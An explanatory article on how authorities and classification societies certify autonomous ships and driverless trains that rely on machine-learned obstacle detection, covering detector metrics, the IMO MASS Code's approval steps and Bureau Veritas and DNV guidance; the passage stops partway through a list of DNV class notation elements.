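# Certifying autonomous ships and driverless trains that rely on machine-learned perception

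## Autonomous ships, driverless trains and perception learned from data

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can operate, to a varying degree, without human interaction. A driverless train runs with nobody in the cab. Each needs a substitute for the person who looks ahead, unless something keeps its path clear. Engineers fit cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and add software that finds boats, people and other obstacles in the sensor data.

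Developers usually train that software on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers until the network's output on a large set of example images agrees with the labels people have given them. The result is a learned perception component. Before a ship or train that depends on one can enter regular service, an authority has to certify that the ship or train meets the applicable safety requirements.

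### What the lookout and the driver do

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to maintain "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times, according to *COLREG*, a summary by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The lookout reports what is out there, and the officer on watch judges whether a collision threatens and whether to turn or slow down. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary code for cargo ships, divides navigation into planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collision and grounding, and following the route. A shipowner can automate any or all of these tasks. The learned component belongs mainly to situational awareness, which includes determining whether a white speck is a sailing boat or a wave.

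Ships already carry other aids for this, and *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each contributes. The automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder, broadcasts a ship's identity and movement, but it updates slowly, can drop out, and does not reveal boats without a transponder. Radar detects such boats, but waves and weather disturb it and its accuracy falls with distance. A camera image shows what kind of object is ahead but does not directly give its speed or position. Combining the three is hard because the software has to work out which radar echo belongs to which boat in the picture. Liu and colleagues' system matched 96.54% of pairs correctly in open water and 74.89% in narrow channels, where several ships often lie in nearly the same direction.

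A train driver has less to decide than a ship's navigator but just as much to watch. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) estimate that about 69% of a driver's tasks involve vision. Drivers read signals, check platforms and level crossings, and monitor the track for anything that should not be on it.

Drivers also notice when the train has hit something, so a driverless train needs another way to detect this. Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, rolled a freight wagon at 5 to 15 km/h over objects such as bones, roof tiles and birch sticks. A neural network distinguished the resulting vibrations from the ordinary jolts of track and switches with a mean accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 85.3% and 88.6% for two methods with fixed thresholds. Learned software can therefore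 be attractive even without a camera, although these were slow runs with a single wagon.

### How an object detector works

The usual learned component is an object detector. For each image, it outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class label ("person", "train") and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. The rest of the system acts only on rectangles whose score exceeds a threshold the designers choose.

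The public test in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers make and measure a network for railway perception. Its object detection task uses 2,500 images taken from trains, with hand-checked rectangles around objects in seven categories. Developers train a network on 1,500 of the images and tune it on 500 more. The last 500 stay hidden for the final test and come from different places, so a network cannot score well by memorising a particular station.

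A common score is average precision at 50, or AP@50. It counts a rectangle as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn one is at least half of the total area that the two cover together, and it summarises the results over all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector would score 100. The best network that Bätz and colleagues tested scored 71.2 for persons, 45.5 for road vehicles and 15.3 for bicycles. Before extra training on railway images, the same network scored only 54.5 for persons. Liu and colleagues found a larger gain at sea, where a small detector with 2.6 million adjustable numbers went from 58.37 to 91.03 after training on pictures of ships. These gains show how strongly a detector's performance depends on its training examples. They do not show that ships are the easier case, because the sea and rail figures come from different images and different tasks.

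Detectors make two kinds of error, missed obstacles (false negatives) and false alarms (false positives). *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) includes a picture from a marina camera with moored boats in front and one small boat near the horizon, which the detector marked with a rectangle. Leaving that boat unmarked would have been a false negative, and marking empty water would have been a false positive. Ripples, clouds and wakes cause both errors in infrared images of ships, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026).

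Engineers measure the two kinds of error with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its rectangles that are right. The marina detector had a recall of 89.68% and a precision of 94.95%, so it missed about ten in every hundred boats, and about five in every hundred rectangles it drew were wrong.

In one railway image, an actor lies on the track while the locomotive backs away for the actor's safety. The image is from *RailGoerl24*, a set of 12,205 images that Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) recorded at a test centre in Görlitz, Germany. If the detector outputs no rectangle around the actor, a driverless train keeps going. The train brakes unnecessarily if the detector puts a rectangle labelled "person" around a shadow between the rails.

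Distance makes both errors more likely because a distant object covers few pixels in the image. The RailGoerl24 camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 85.7 degrees, so an adult 240 metres away is only eight to ten pixels tall. A longer lens would help but would narrow the view.

Lowering the confidence threshold makes the system miss fewer obstacles but raise more false alarms. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) treats the missed obstacle as the hazard. For a train, a miss is clearly the worse error, but false alarms can also cause harm. Hard braking can throw standing passengers off their feet, and a ship that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there may turn into the path of another vessel.

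### Closed tracks, open tracks and the open sea

Metros have run without drivers since the 1970s, and fully automated lines now total over 2,300 km worldwide, according to a study by the operator RATP Dev, reported by Railway PRO. Almost none of this experience is relevant to obstacle detection, because operators restrict access to the track and often put doors along the platform edge so that the control system can assume the track is clear. The Nuremberg metro has a metal bracket just above the rail that folds back if it hits something, which registers a collision but does not prevent it.

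Ordinary railways have level crossings, open platforms and long stretches without a fence. Closing these off would be a separate project from automating the trains, so the trains need detectors. The rail industry uses a grade of automation (GoA) to describe how much a technical system has taken over. The table combines the descriptions in Herrmann and colleagues; Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an account of a German research project on driverless regional trains; and Zeller's *safe.trAIn* (2025), a Siemens presentation on the same project.

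| Grade | Who or what runs the train | Who or what watches for obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, with a safeguard against overlooked signals | Driver |
| GoA2 | Technical system between stops; the driver starts it and works the doors | Driver |
| GoA3 | Technical system; an attendant on board works the doors and can take over | Technical system |
| GoA4 | Technical system; no staff on board, though a control centre can intervene | Technical system |

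The important step here is from GoA2 to GoA3, because up to GoA2 a person still looks out of the front window, even if they do little else.

Ships have no closed track, and any yacht may cross a cargo ship's course. The MASS Code describes modes of operation rather than ranking ships on a numbered scale. Functions may be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode can change during a voyage. For example, a crew might take a ship out of harbour, leave the open-sea passage to an autonomous navigation system, and hand the approach to operators in a remote operations centre ashore. Every mode requires a human master who is responsible for the ship and able to intervene. The master may be ashore only if nobody is on board. When IMO (2026) announced the code, it noted that few ships yet sail entirely without a crew or under remote control, although the number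 of successful trials is growing.

### Stopping, turning and waiting

A train cannot steer around obstacles, which simplifies the detector's task to deciding whether an object lies in the train's path. That decision has to be exact, because a person standing safely on a platform may be only a metre or two from where their presence would be an emergency. The detector therefore has to locate the rails as well as the object.

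Steel wheels also grip steel rails poorly, and braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a passenger train braking hard loses 1 metre per second every second, a round figure, it needs about 60 metres to stop from 40 km/h, 390 metres from 100 km/h and nearly a kilometre from 160 km/h. In German field experiments listed by Tagiew and Balaji, the median distance at which people detected a person on the track was 240 metres by day, 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket, and under 60 metres at night. With 240 metres of warning and no delay in braking, a train can stop from just under 80 km/h. A train travelling at 160 km/h would still be moving at about 140 km/h when it hit the person.

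At high speed, human drivers often cannot prevent a collision, and the railway relies on signalling to keep trains apart and on people to stay off the line. A machine that only matched the driver would not change this, but better sensors might if they could detect obstacles a kilometre away.

Distances at sea are longer, and encounters develop more slowly. Other ships are often several nautical miles away, well beyond the 100 to 200 metres that Liu and colleagues give as the useful range of lidar on road vehicles. Two ships four nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, meet in eight minutes. That leaves plenty of time to turn, which is the normal way to avoid a collision. A detector can also examine the same boat in thousands of successive frames in that time, but these are far from independent chances to detect it, because whatever hid the boat in one frame will probably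 hide it in the next.

A ship has no brakes, and although it can reverse its propeller, a heavy hull still travels a long way before it stops. The rudder also loses its effect as the water flowing past it slows. The collision regulations therefore require a safe speed at which the ship can stop within a distance that suits the circumstances.

A stopped train can usually wait where it is, because the signalling system holds other trains back (a fire or a long tunnel would be an exception). A stopped ship drifts with wind and current, perhaps towards rocks or across a shipping lane. "If in doubt, stop" is a workable rule for much of the railway, but at sea the safe response depends on where the ship is. IMO therefore allows a MASS several predefined fallback states for when it can no longer operate within its limits.

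### Who certifies

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, and sails under that country's law. The MASS Code calls the flag state's government the Administration. The Administration either issues the ship's safety certificate itself or leaves this to an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society such as DNV or Lloyd's Register. Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them.

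In the European Union, a train's manufacturer or operator carries out a risk assessment, and an independent assessment body examines it. The European Union Agency for Railways then authorises the vehicle. If the train will run in only one country, the applicant can apply to the national safety authority instead. Tagiew and Balaji place a perception system for driverless trains under the rules for on-board control and signalling equipment, which require this kind of risk assessment.

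In either field, the applicant may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Certification compares what a component does with a specification of what it should do, but a learned component has no complete specification. The specification for a door control might require that the train cannot move off while a door is open, and an engineer can trace that requirement into the program and test the cases. Nobody can write the corresponding requirement for detecting a person on the track, because it would have to define which patterns of pixels show a person, in any clothing, posture, weather and light. Gleirscher and colleagues speak of an "infinite variety" of possible obstacles and point out that the established European rail standards do not consider functions whose behaviour depends on machine learning. Such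 a function behaves according to its training examples, including patterns in them that nobody intended. Tagiew and colleagues therefore left their actors' faces unblurred, because a network trained on blurred faces might have learned to find blur instead of people. The safety requirement, which rail engineers state as a safety integrity level, is the same for learned components as for others, but Zeller found no generally accepted method in the standards for showing that a neural network meets it.

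## The international code for autonomous ships

IMO's safety conventions assume that a ship has a crew on board. In 2018, three IMO committees, responsible for maritime safety, legal questions and port formalities, began to examine how their conventions could apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). These regulatory scoping exercises led to the MASS Code. Meanwhile, the Maritime Safety Committee issued interim guidelines (MSC.1/Circ.1604) for owners who wanted to run trials.

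A working group prepared successive drafts of the Code, and in autumn 2025 it met between sessions of IMO's Maritime Safety Committee to work on the duties of crews and remote operators. The draft was nearly complete when the committee met in London from 13 to 22 May 2026. The *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) lists the remaining proposals, most of which concerned wording and consistency. The certificate forms were still missing, and China submitted a set. Some delegations wanted to leave new substantive issues until countries had used the Code for a while. The committee adopted the Code at that session, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Because the Code is voluntary, its provisions use "should" where a binding code would use "shall".

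The Code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. It supplements the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. A ship with extra automation counts as a MASS only if the technology augments or replaces something the crew on board would otherwise do, and the Administration considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The Code then applies to that function even if a full crew on board handles everything else. A cargo ship with an officer on the bridge and an automated lookout could therefore need approval under the Code.

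### From concept to certificate

Suppose an owner plans a 120-metre container ship to sail between two North Sea ports. An autonomous navigation system will control the ship on the open-sea leg, using a learned detector on the camera images, and the master will sit in a remote operations centre ashore. Under the Code, whoever applies for approval is the submitter. IMO sets out five steps, which may overlap, for the submitter and the Administration.

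The first step is preliminary design development. The submitter writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its functions, where it will sail and what people will do. All later assessments start from this document. A high-level risk assessment identifies the functions most important to safety, and the container ship's lookout would certainly be one. The submitter also drafts an approval basis, which lists the requirements the ship must meet.

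Most of the paperwork belongs to the second step, preliminary design approval:

- A full risk assessment covers every function that autonomous or remote operation affects.
- A task allocation summary sets out what people do and what software does in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should let the Administration judge the operators' workload.
- A regulatory gap analysis lists each departure from existing rules and justifies the alternative as equivalent. The container ship would need an entry for the missing lookout on the bridge.
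- A verification and validation plan describes how the submitter will test the systems and the whole ship, including their response to faults and to incorrect or unexpected inputs.

By the end of this step, the design should be clear enough for the two sides to set testable performance criteria. A required detection rate for the container ship's cameras would first appear here and would apply only to this ship.

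The third step is testing. IMO recommends model tests or simulation before a full-scale test of the ship. It accepts simulation as part of the evidence, but says it "should not replace full-scale testing". This is a sensible precaution for a camera system, because simulated spray and glare may differ from the real thing. However, a week of sea trials may not include rare hazards that a simulator can generate thousands of times, such as an unlit rowing boat at dusk.

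The ship may begin operating during this step under a provisional certificate, but only after the submitter has tested the individual systems and the Administration has accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the ship to a stated area and period, and the submitter should add safeguards that the final design will not have. The container ship, for example, could keep a crew on the bridge. Before adoption, some delegations were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state would issue provisional certificates. The adopted text gives the task to the Administration, and so to the flag state.

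The fourth step is final approval, for which the submitter provides the test reports, a summary of why each alternative solution is equivalent, and a statement that the ship meets the approval basis. After an initial survey, the ship receives its MASS Safety Certificate. The attached record lists the ship's limits, fallback states and authorised departures from other rules.

The fifth step is operation, with annual, intermediate and renewal surveys. If a change alters the concept of operations, the submitter repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment. IMO's example is a remote operations centre that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second.

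Software updates can also require an extra survey. The Code counts as a major modification any update that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability of any software system". A retrained detector fits this description poorly, because new training can change which boats the network detects while the program remains compatible, secure and stable. The list of modifications is open-ended, so an Administration can still insist on a survey, but a developer could argue that retraining is routine maintenance. The Code separately requires the owner to re-evaluate the concept of operations after a software change.

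### The conventional ship as yardstick

Throughout this procedure, the Administration judges the ship against the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". IMO does not express that level in collisions per voyage or any other unit, and gives no figure for how well a human lookout performs. The submitter and the Administration have to agree on the evaluation criteria themselves.

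The result of the comparison could depend heavily on the baseline. Accident statistics for conventional ships include accidents caused by tired officers and neglected lookouts, so matching those statistics would be easier than matching a crew that follows every rule. The word "expected" suggests the stricter baseline but does not settle the question.

The approval process also covers the ship as a whole. An owner might therefore argue that better radar and a lower speed make up for a camera detector that misses more small boats than a person would. That could be a good argument, but assessing it requires knowing how often the detector and a person each miss a boat, and the Code gives neither figure.

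### A voyage into fog

The Code limits autonomous operation both for the whole ship and for each system. The ship's operational envelope describes its capabilities and limits. The envelope includes each system's operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which that system can work as intended.

Suppose the container ship's envelope allows 14 knots when visibility is at least two nautical miles. In lower visibility it allows 6 knots, but only if a remote operator watches the radar and no more than four other ships are within six nautical miles. The camera detector's design domain covers only visibility of at least two nautical miles.

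The ship leaves port in clear weather and later enters a fog bank, where visibility drops to half a nautical mile. The camera system is now outside its design domain. It should detect this, and the operator should receive an alert. The ship continues on radar and AIS but slows to 6 knots, so that it takes five minutes to cover that half mile instead of about two. This is a degraded state, in which one system has left its domain but the ship is still within its envelope and can carry on.

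Then a fishing fleet appears on the radar, and nine vessels are now within six nautical miles. The container ship has left its envelope and should enter one of its two predefined fallback states. In a shipping lane it moves slowly out of the lane, and in open water it holds its position. It notifies the operator and returns to normal operation once the fog lifts or the fleet moves away.

While the ship is holding position, a thruster fails and the wind pushes it towards a shoal. Neither fallback state covers this, so the operator activates a contingency plan to drop the anchor remotely, warn nearby ships and call a tug. If the ship had left its envelope without entering a fallback state, it would have been in what the Code calls an unsafe state.

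The code's terminology is not entirely consistent. The chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which would be a degraded state under the chapter on operations. It would help if submitters defined both terms in the concept of operations.

A more serious difficulty is that the whole sequence depends on the ship detecting that its cameras are no longer reliable. A visibility meter can do this in thick fog. But even when visibility, wind and waves are within limits, low sun, salt on the lens or a type of boat missing from the training images can make the detector miss a vessel and output no rectangle, as it would for empty water.

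The Code requires each autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. This is easy for wind speed, which an instrument can measure. For a learned component, developers would also need out-of-distribution detection, a run-time check of whether an input differs from the model's training data. The Code does not mention such checks or specify how reliable they should be.

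### Human oversight

The Code relies on people to handle problems that the software does not detect. Under section 8.7, crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and override it. They should always be prepared to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task", and should have ample time and information to do so. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

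In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of the near-final draft, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in the Code, which defines autonomous systems by their ability to act without human intervention but also requires human oversight. Friedman therefore doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

The two provisions can be reconciled, because a system can be capable of steering the ship by itself "under specified conditions", in the definition's words, while a person supervises. But Friedman is right about the practical effect, since an owner who needs a qualified person ready at all times cannot simply do away with the watch. The industry seems to have accepted this. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards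 supervised and remotely supported operation.

Supervision helps less with a learned detector than with most other equipment, because an operator needs a reason to intervene. Fog triggers an alert, but a boat that the detector misses in clear weather does not. The operator would have to notice the boat on the radar or in the live video. Watching both closely enough to do this reliably amounts to keeping the lookout that the owner wanted to automate. An operator who checks only occasionally may have too little time to understand the situation and act, and the Code does not define "ample time" in minutes.

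### What the Code requires of software

Chapter 10 of the Code contains eight software principles. The table summarises each one and adds a question an assessor would still have to answer for the container ship's detector.

| Principle | Requirement | Open question for a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | An explicit design domain, use only within the concept of operations, and a risk assessment | How can the developer describe the images on which the network works? |
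| Reliability | Testing and assurance of continued effectiveness over the software's life | How often may it miss a boat? |
| Safety and security | Measures against harm and attack throughout its operational life | How much risk may remain? |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparent and explainable software, with auditable methods and data sources | Does each detection need an explanation? |
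| Accountability | Software that auditors can trace to those who develop, deploy or operate it | Which training records and versions must the developer keep? |
| Robustness | Consistent performance in a variety of circumstances within its domain | Which circumstances, and how consistent? |
| Controllability | Means for operators to verify outputs at any time and take over | What independent view of the sea do they need? |
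| Unintended bias | Design and development that prevent it | What counts as bias in a boat detector? |

Explainability is the hardest principle to apply. The provision first requires software to be explainable "for all decision-making processes". Taken literally, this would require a developer to explain why the detector marked one white speck and ignored another. The difference comes from a calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

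The provision then describes a more modest aim, that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its developers built it. Good records of the training images, labels and tests could achieve this. An Administration could defend either reading, but the literal one might require it to reject every neural network.

The principle on unintended bias is one sentence long and does not define bias. In a ship detector, bias would likely mean detecting some types of vessel less reliably than others. If the training images show mostly large steel ships, the network may miss kayaks and wooden fishing boats far more often, and a good average score could hide the difference. An Administration could cite this principle to demand separate results for each type of vessel, but it would have to choose the acceptable scores itself.

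Under the Code, ships should store operational data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. The Code does not specifically require them to keep camera images, but if they do, investigators could run the images through the detector again after a collision to find out whether it had missed the other vessel.

Section 16.4.2, on situational awareness, is the closest the Code comes to a rule for an automated lookout. Its functional requirement is that the navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness" for safe navigation. Three expected performances spell this out:

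1. The system continuously monitors all the information necessary for safe navigation, based on the operational envelope.
2. It continuously analyses the situation, perceives relevant elements of the surroundings and predicts how they will develop.
3. It makes the information and analysis accessible as necessary.

These provisions do not specify a distance at which the system should detect a ten-metre boat, a maximum rate of misses or false alarms, or a test method. The collision regulations' requirement for a "proper look-out" is no more precise, but it applies to people, whose training and eyesight IMO regulates separately. The Code has no equivalent qualification for a detector.

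Chapter 10 suggests that developers may use software quality assurance standards, and its footnotes refer to eight documents or series, none of which is specifically a standard for machine learning. They cover software quality, integrated navigation systems, digital interfaces, computer-based systems on ships and cyber risk, and include IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which uses safety integrity levels.

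The Code, including its annexes and certificate forms, refers only to software and never uses the terms "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" or "neural network". IMO nevertheless announced it as a framework for "AI-enabled" ships, and Friedman thought that the definition of autonomy implied control by AI. An owner can therefore seek approval for a learned detector, but the Code has no provisions specifically for one.

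### Goals without figures

IMO describes the Code as goal-based and technology-neutral, and there are good reasons for this approach. *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot's article for IMarEST, a professional institute of marine engineers, points out that maritime autonomy ranges from small survey vessels to large remotely operated ships. The technology is also changing too quickly for rules built around particular solutions. A code that prescribed today's cameras and networks might soon prevent owners from installing better ones. In May, several delegations similarly warned against unintended barriers in areas where experience is still growing.

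Talbot accepts this argument but thinks considerable work remains before an engineer can prove that a system meets a requirement in the Code. Someone has to decide which conditions mark the limits of the design domain, how a vessel detects that it is approaching them, and what evidence shows that the fallback is safe. Talbot considers these proper questions for industry and regulators. The danger is that each operator, supplier, classification society and government will answer them differently.

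Under the Code, the Administration makes the final decision. It can waive chapters on particular functions if they do not fit the ship's concept of operations, and can accept an alternative approval process. Delegates in May noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. Administrations can delegate the work to classification societies, whose rules are more specific about machine learning, but still need to judge whether the result is good enough.

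Shipowners can also choose where to register their ships, so an owner might look for a lenient flag state. The Code offers some protection against this, because a certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new Administration should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. An owner therefore can't get a certificate from a lenient register and then use it under a stricter one, but the rule does not raise the lenient register's standards.

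IMO could set detection distances for an automated lookout whether it uses cameras, lidar or something new. Its performance standards for ship radar already set them for targets such as a buoy or a small boat, and leave the design to the manufacturer. A better reason than technological neutrality for leaving such figures out for now is that nobody has yet agreed on a suitable set of test scenes or on how well the lookout must perform. A number chosen in 2026 might have been wrong, and developers would have optimised their systems to meet it.

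Coastal states may also decide for themselves whether to accept autonomous ships. The resolution adopting the Code urges governments to facilitate the operation of compliant ships, but Friedman notes a possible conflict with the law of the sea. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, which they can lose by collecting information that harms the coastal state's security. An autonomous ship might do this unintentionally, especially if it constantly records its surroundings with cameras and radar. Approval by its flag state would not settle the resulting dispute.

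### The road to a binding code

IMO plans to replace the voluntary Code with a mandatory one based on lessons from an experience-building phase. During this phase, governments and industry will submit data on ships operating under the voluntary Code, and IMO will analyse the data in a series of reports. Work on the mandatory text should begin in 2028. IMO aims to adopt it by 1 July 2030, together with a new SOLAS chapter, and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

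In May, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the dates, with the option of revisiting them. IMO does not have to complete the experience-building phase before it adopts the mandatory code, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026).

As of early December 2026, that phase has no framework. The working group ran out of time to discuss one in May, so the committee left the task to its next session, MSC 112. IMO's *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026) lists that session for 14 to 18 December 2026. Governments have no agreed reporting template or data repository, although the Code has been in effect for five months. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea has proposed a three-stage approach modelled on IMO's experience with ballast water rules.

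How much IMO can learn about automated lookouts will depend on the data it collects. Few ships are available to study. The current stage of Japan's national programme, for example, involves four vessels and two remote operations centres. With so few ships, there may be no collisions for years even if their detectors regularly miss small boats, because most missed boats are not on a collision course. IMO would therefore learn very little from accident reports alone. A more useful reporting form would also record every vessel that the detector missed but the crew, the radar or a remote operator detected, along with the distance, the weather and the type of boat.

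## What classification societies ask of machine learning systems

An Administration that has to judge the container ship's camera lookout will often hand the technical work to a classification society. Several societies had guidance on autonomous ships years before the MASS Code, and some have since added documents on machine learning. These cover data, training and records in far more detail than the Code does. But most are advisory, and they largely leave each project to decide how well a detector must perform.

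### How guidance becomes binding

An owner who wants a ship in class must follow the classification society's rules, but guidance is optional unless someone requires it. The French society Bureau Veritas lists rule notes and guidance notes separately in its catalogue, *Rules for classification, Rule Notes and Guidance Notes*. Its rule notes, numbered with the prefix NR, include one for unmanned surface vessels. Its document on machine learning, NI692, is a guidance note.

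A shipyard can write a classification society's guidance note into its contract with a supplier, or a government can accept the note as a basis for approval. DNV offers its guideline for autonomous ships, CG-0264, for use in agreement with flag states, where DNV acts as an independent verifier between the government and the applicant. Under the MASS Code, a submitter could also name a society's guidance in the approval basis, and the ship would then have to meet it.

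Documents issued after an assessment can certify very different things. The descriptions of type approval and product certification below follow DNV's *Autoremote systems*, a page on how the society assesses equipment for autonomous and remotely operated ships.

| Document | What it certifies | What it covers of a learned lookout |
|---|---|---|
| Class notation | The ship meets the society's rules for a particular function or feature | The lookout as one part of the ship's navigation |
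| Type approval | A product meets stated requirements, independently of any one ship | The detector itself, in the version and conditions assessed |
| Product certificate | A product suits the vessel concept for which the society assessed it | The detector as part of that concept |
| Approval in principle | The main ideas of a design agree with the rules, within a defined scope | The plan for the detector, perhaps before anyone has trained it |
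| Statement of compliance | A product or design agrees with a named document, which may lie outside the class rules | Whatever the named document covers |

An approval in principle is useful to a company looking for customers, but it is easy to overrate because it is based only on the design and cannot establish how many boats a network misses. MarineLink reported one for GAMA, a system for converting existing vessels to autonomous operation, after Bureau Veritas compared the system's design principles with NI641, the society's guidelines for autonomous shipping.

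Type approval comes closest to certifying the learned component, although it suits a detector less well than a pump, which works much the same on any ship. A detector trained on images from a high bridge may do worse on a small ship, where the camera is nearer the water and boats appear against a different background. A useful type approval would therefore have to specify the camera, its height and the operating waters as well as the software version.

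### Bureau Veritas and its 18 documents

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025) covers a machine learning system from the description of its task through data collection, development and testing to operation and maintenance, with risk management throughout. The society asks for 18 documents, which it divides between a provider, who develops the system, and a deployer, who adapts, operates and supervises it. The same company can fill both roles.

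The first documents describe what the system is for and where it works. They apply the MASS Code's vocabulary to the learned system instead of the ship, so the container ship would have one operational envelope for the vessel and another for its lookout. In Bureau Veritas' sample, the design domain requires visibility above two nautical miles, at least 90% data coverage from the sensors and a live connection to shore. A functional analysis then separates the learned steps from the rest. For a collision warning, preparing the image and detecting a target in it rely on machine learning, while recording the image does not.

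The deployer must also state how much the system does alone, on a scale from A0 to A4, and how closely people oversee it, from H1 to H4. The container ship's open-sea leg would probably be A3, meaning the system acts without approval but always informs the operator, and H2, meaning the operator monitors the system and can step in at once.

Bureau Veritas is most demanding about data. For every dataset, the documents should give the source, size, reason for selection, earlier processing and suspected biases. A sample entry describes 50,000 labelled images of vessels and obstacles, most of them taken in daylight, which might make the detector less accurate at night. Another describes a set of AIS tracks with few small vessels. People with relevant expertise should label the images, others should cross-check the labels where practicable, and no training image should reappear in the test data.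 For each bias found, the documents should explain its cause, its consequences and what the developer did about it. This gives an assessor much more to check than the MASS Code, which has a single sentence on bias.

The provider then evaluates the model on eight dimensions, which include performance, robustness, security and explainability. For each one, the provider picks a metric, justifies the choice, sets an acceptable score and reports the result. The deployer tests the complete system under real conditions, including the operator's ability to override it. Bureau Veritas illustrates these reports with the following figures:

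| Measure | Sample criterion | Sample result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of predictions that are right) | At least 0.90 | 0.905 on test data |
| Overlap between predicted and true rectangles | Mean of at least 0.75 | Mean 0.77, lowest 0.69 |
| Accuracy after small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels | At least 0.85 | Mean 0.88, lowest 0.83 |
| Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data | At least 0.80 | Mean 0.82, lowest 0.76 |
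| Response to an operator's override | Within 1 second | Mean 0.78 s, slowest 0.95 s |
| Recovery when the operating state changes | Within 2 seconds | Mean 1.4 s, slowest 1.9 s |

These figures show how to fill in a report and are not pass marks. The nearest thing to a limit is an example about the criteria for monitoring the system in operation. The deployer should make these criteria "as stringent as possible", and the society may reject them. For example, it might consider a maximum error rate of 0.3 insufficient. This excludes very little, since most captains would already be alarmed by a lookout that was wrong three times in ten.

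The sample metrics would also be a poor set for a lookout. If five in every hundred images from the open sea contain a boat, a detector that never reports one is right 95% of the time and passes the accuracy criterion. Measuring overlap may not reveal the problem, because developers often calculate it only for boats that the detector has found. The sample report omits the obvious metric, recall, which is the share of real boats found. A provider can add it, and a competent assessor would insist that they do.

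In two rows of the sample, the lowest accuracy falls below the criterion, yet the comments are favourable because the mean is high enough. If the low scores came from glare or dusk, the mean would hide poor performance in the conditions where the ship most needs a warning. The override meets its limit even in the slowest trial, which engineers can reasonably require of a stop button but nobody knows how to require of a neural network.

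### Risks without frequencies

Bureau Veritas' guidelines include sample risk assessments in three tables, one for data, one for development and operation, and one for human factors. Each row lists a hazard with its causes, consequences and countermeasures. For instance, if training and test images overlap, the test scores are unrealistically high and the model fails after deployment, so the developer has to separate the datasets. A company that supplies both the system and its training data has a conflict of interest, and the countermeasures are objective data selection and open documentation. Operators who trust the system too much need training.

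The society asks for the severity of each risk (low, medium or high) only "if possible", and does not ask for its frequency. The tables therefore work as a checklist, and a good one, of things that go wrong in machine learning projects. They cannot show whether the ship is as safe as a conventional one, which is the comparison the MASS Code requires.

One row deals with silent failure, which Bureau Veritas defines as a failure without errors, alerts or detectable anomalies. It proposes human supervision and alert mechanisms as countermeasures. An alert is unlikely to catch such a failure unless it compares the detector's output with another source, such as radar. Bureau Veritas also wants the system to log a confidence score for each output and gives 80% as an example minimum, but if the detector misses a boat, there is no output to score.

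The radar remains as a safeguard, but Bureau Veritas's NI692 does not cover the integration of learned systems into larger systems. The deployer tests whether the lookout is compatible with the rest of the ship, but the guidelines give no method for working out how far the radar compensates for what the camera misses.

### DNV and the argument for the whole ship

DNV's guideline CG-0264, first issued in 2018, begins with the ship and contains two assessment procedures. DNV's *Autoremote vessels* describes the first, concept qualification, in which the society examines the concept of operations, the approach to safety, design and maintenance, the verification and validation plans, and the test reports. The second, system qualification, covers the safety, performance, reliability, availability and maintainability of any novel equipment. A supplier can also seek system qualification without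 a particular ship in mind, which can lead to type approval.

Since 1 January 2025, owners have also been able to apply for DNV's class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, known as AROS. According to DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, a notation combines three pieces of information:

- the function, which is navigation, engineering, operations or safety
- the mode of operation, which is remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy
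- the location of control, which is on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two

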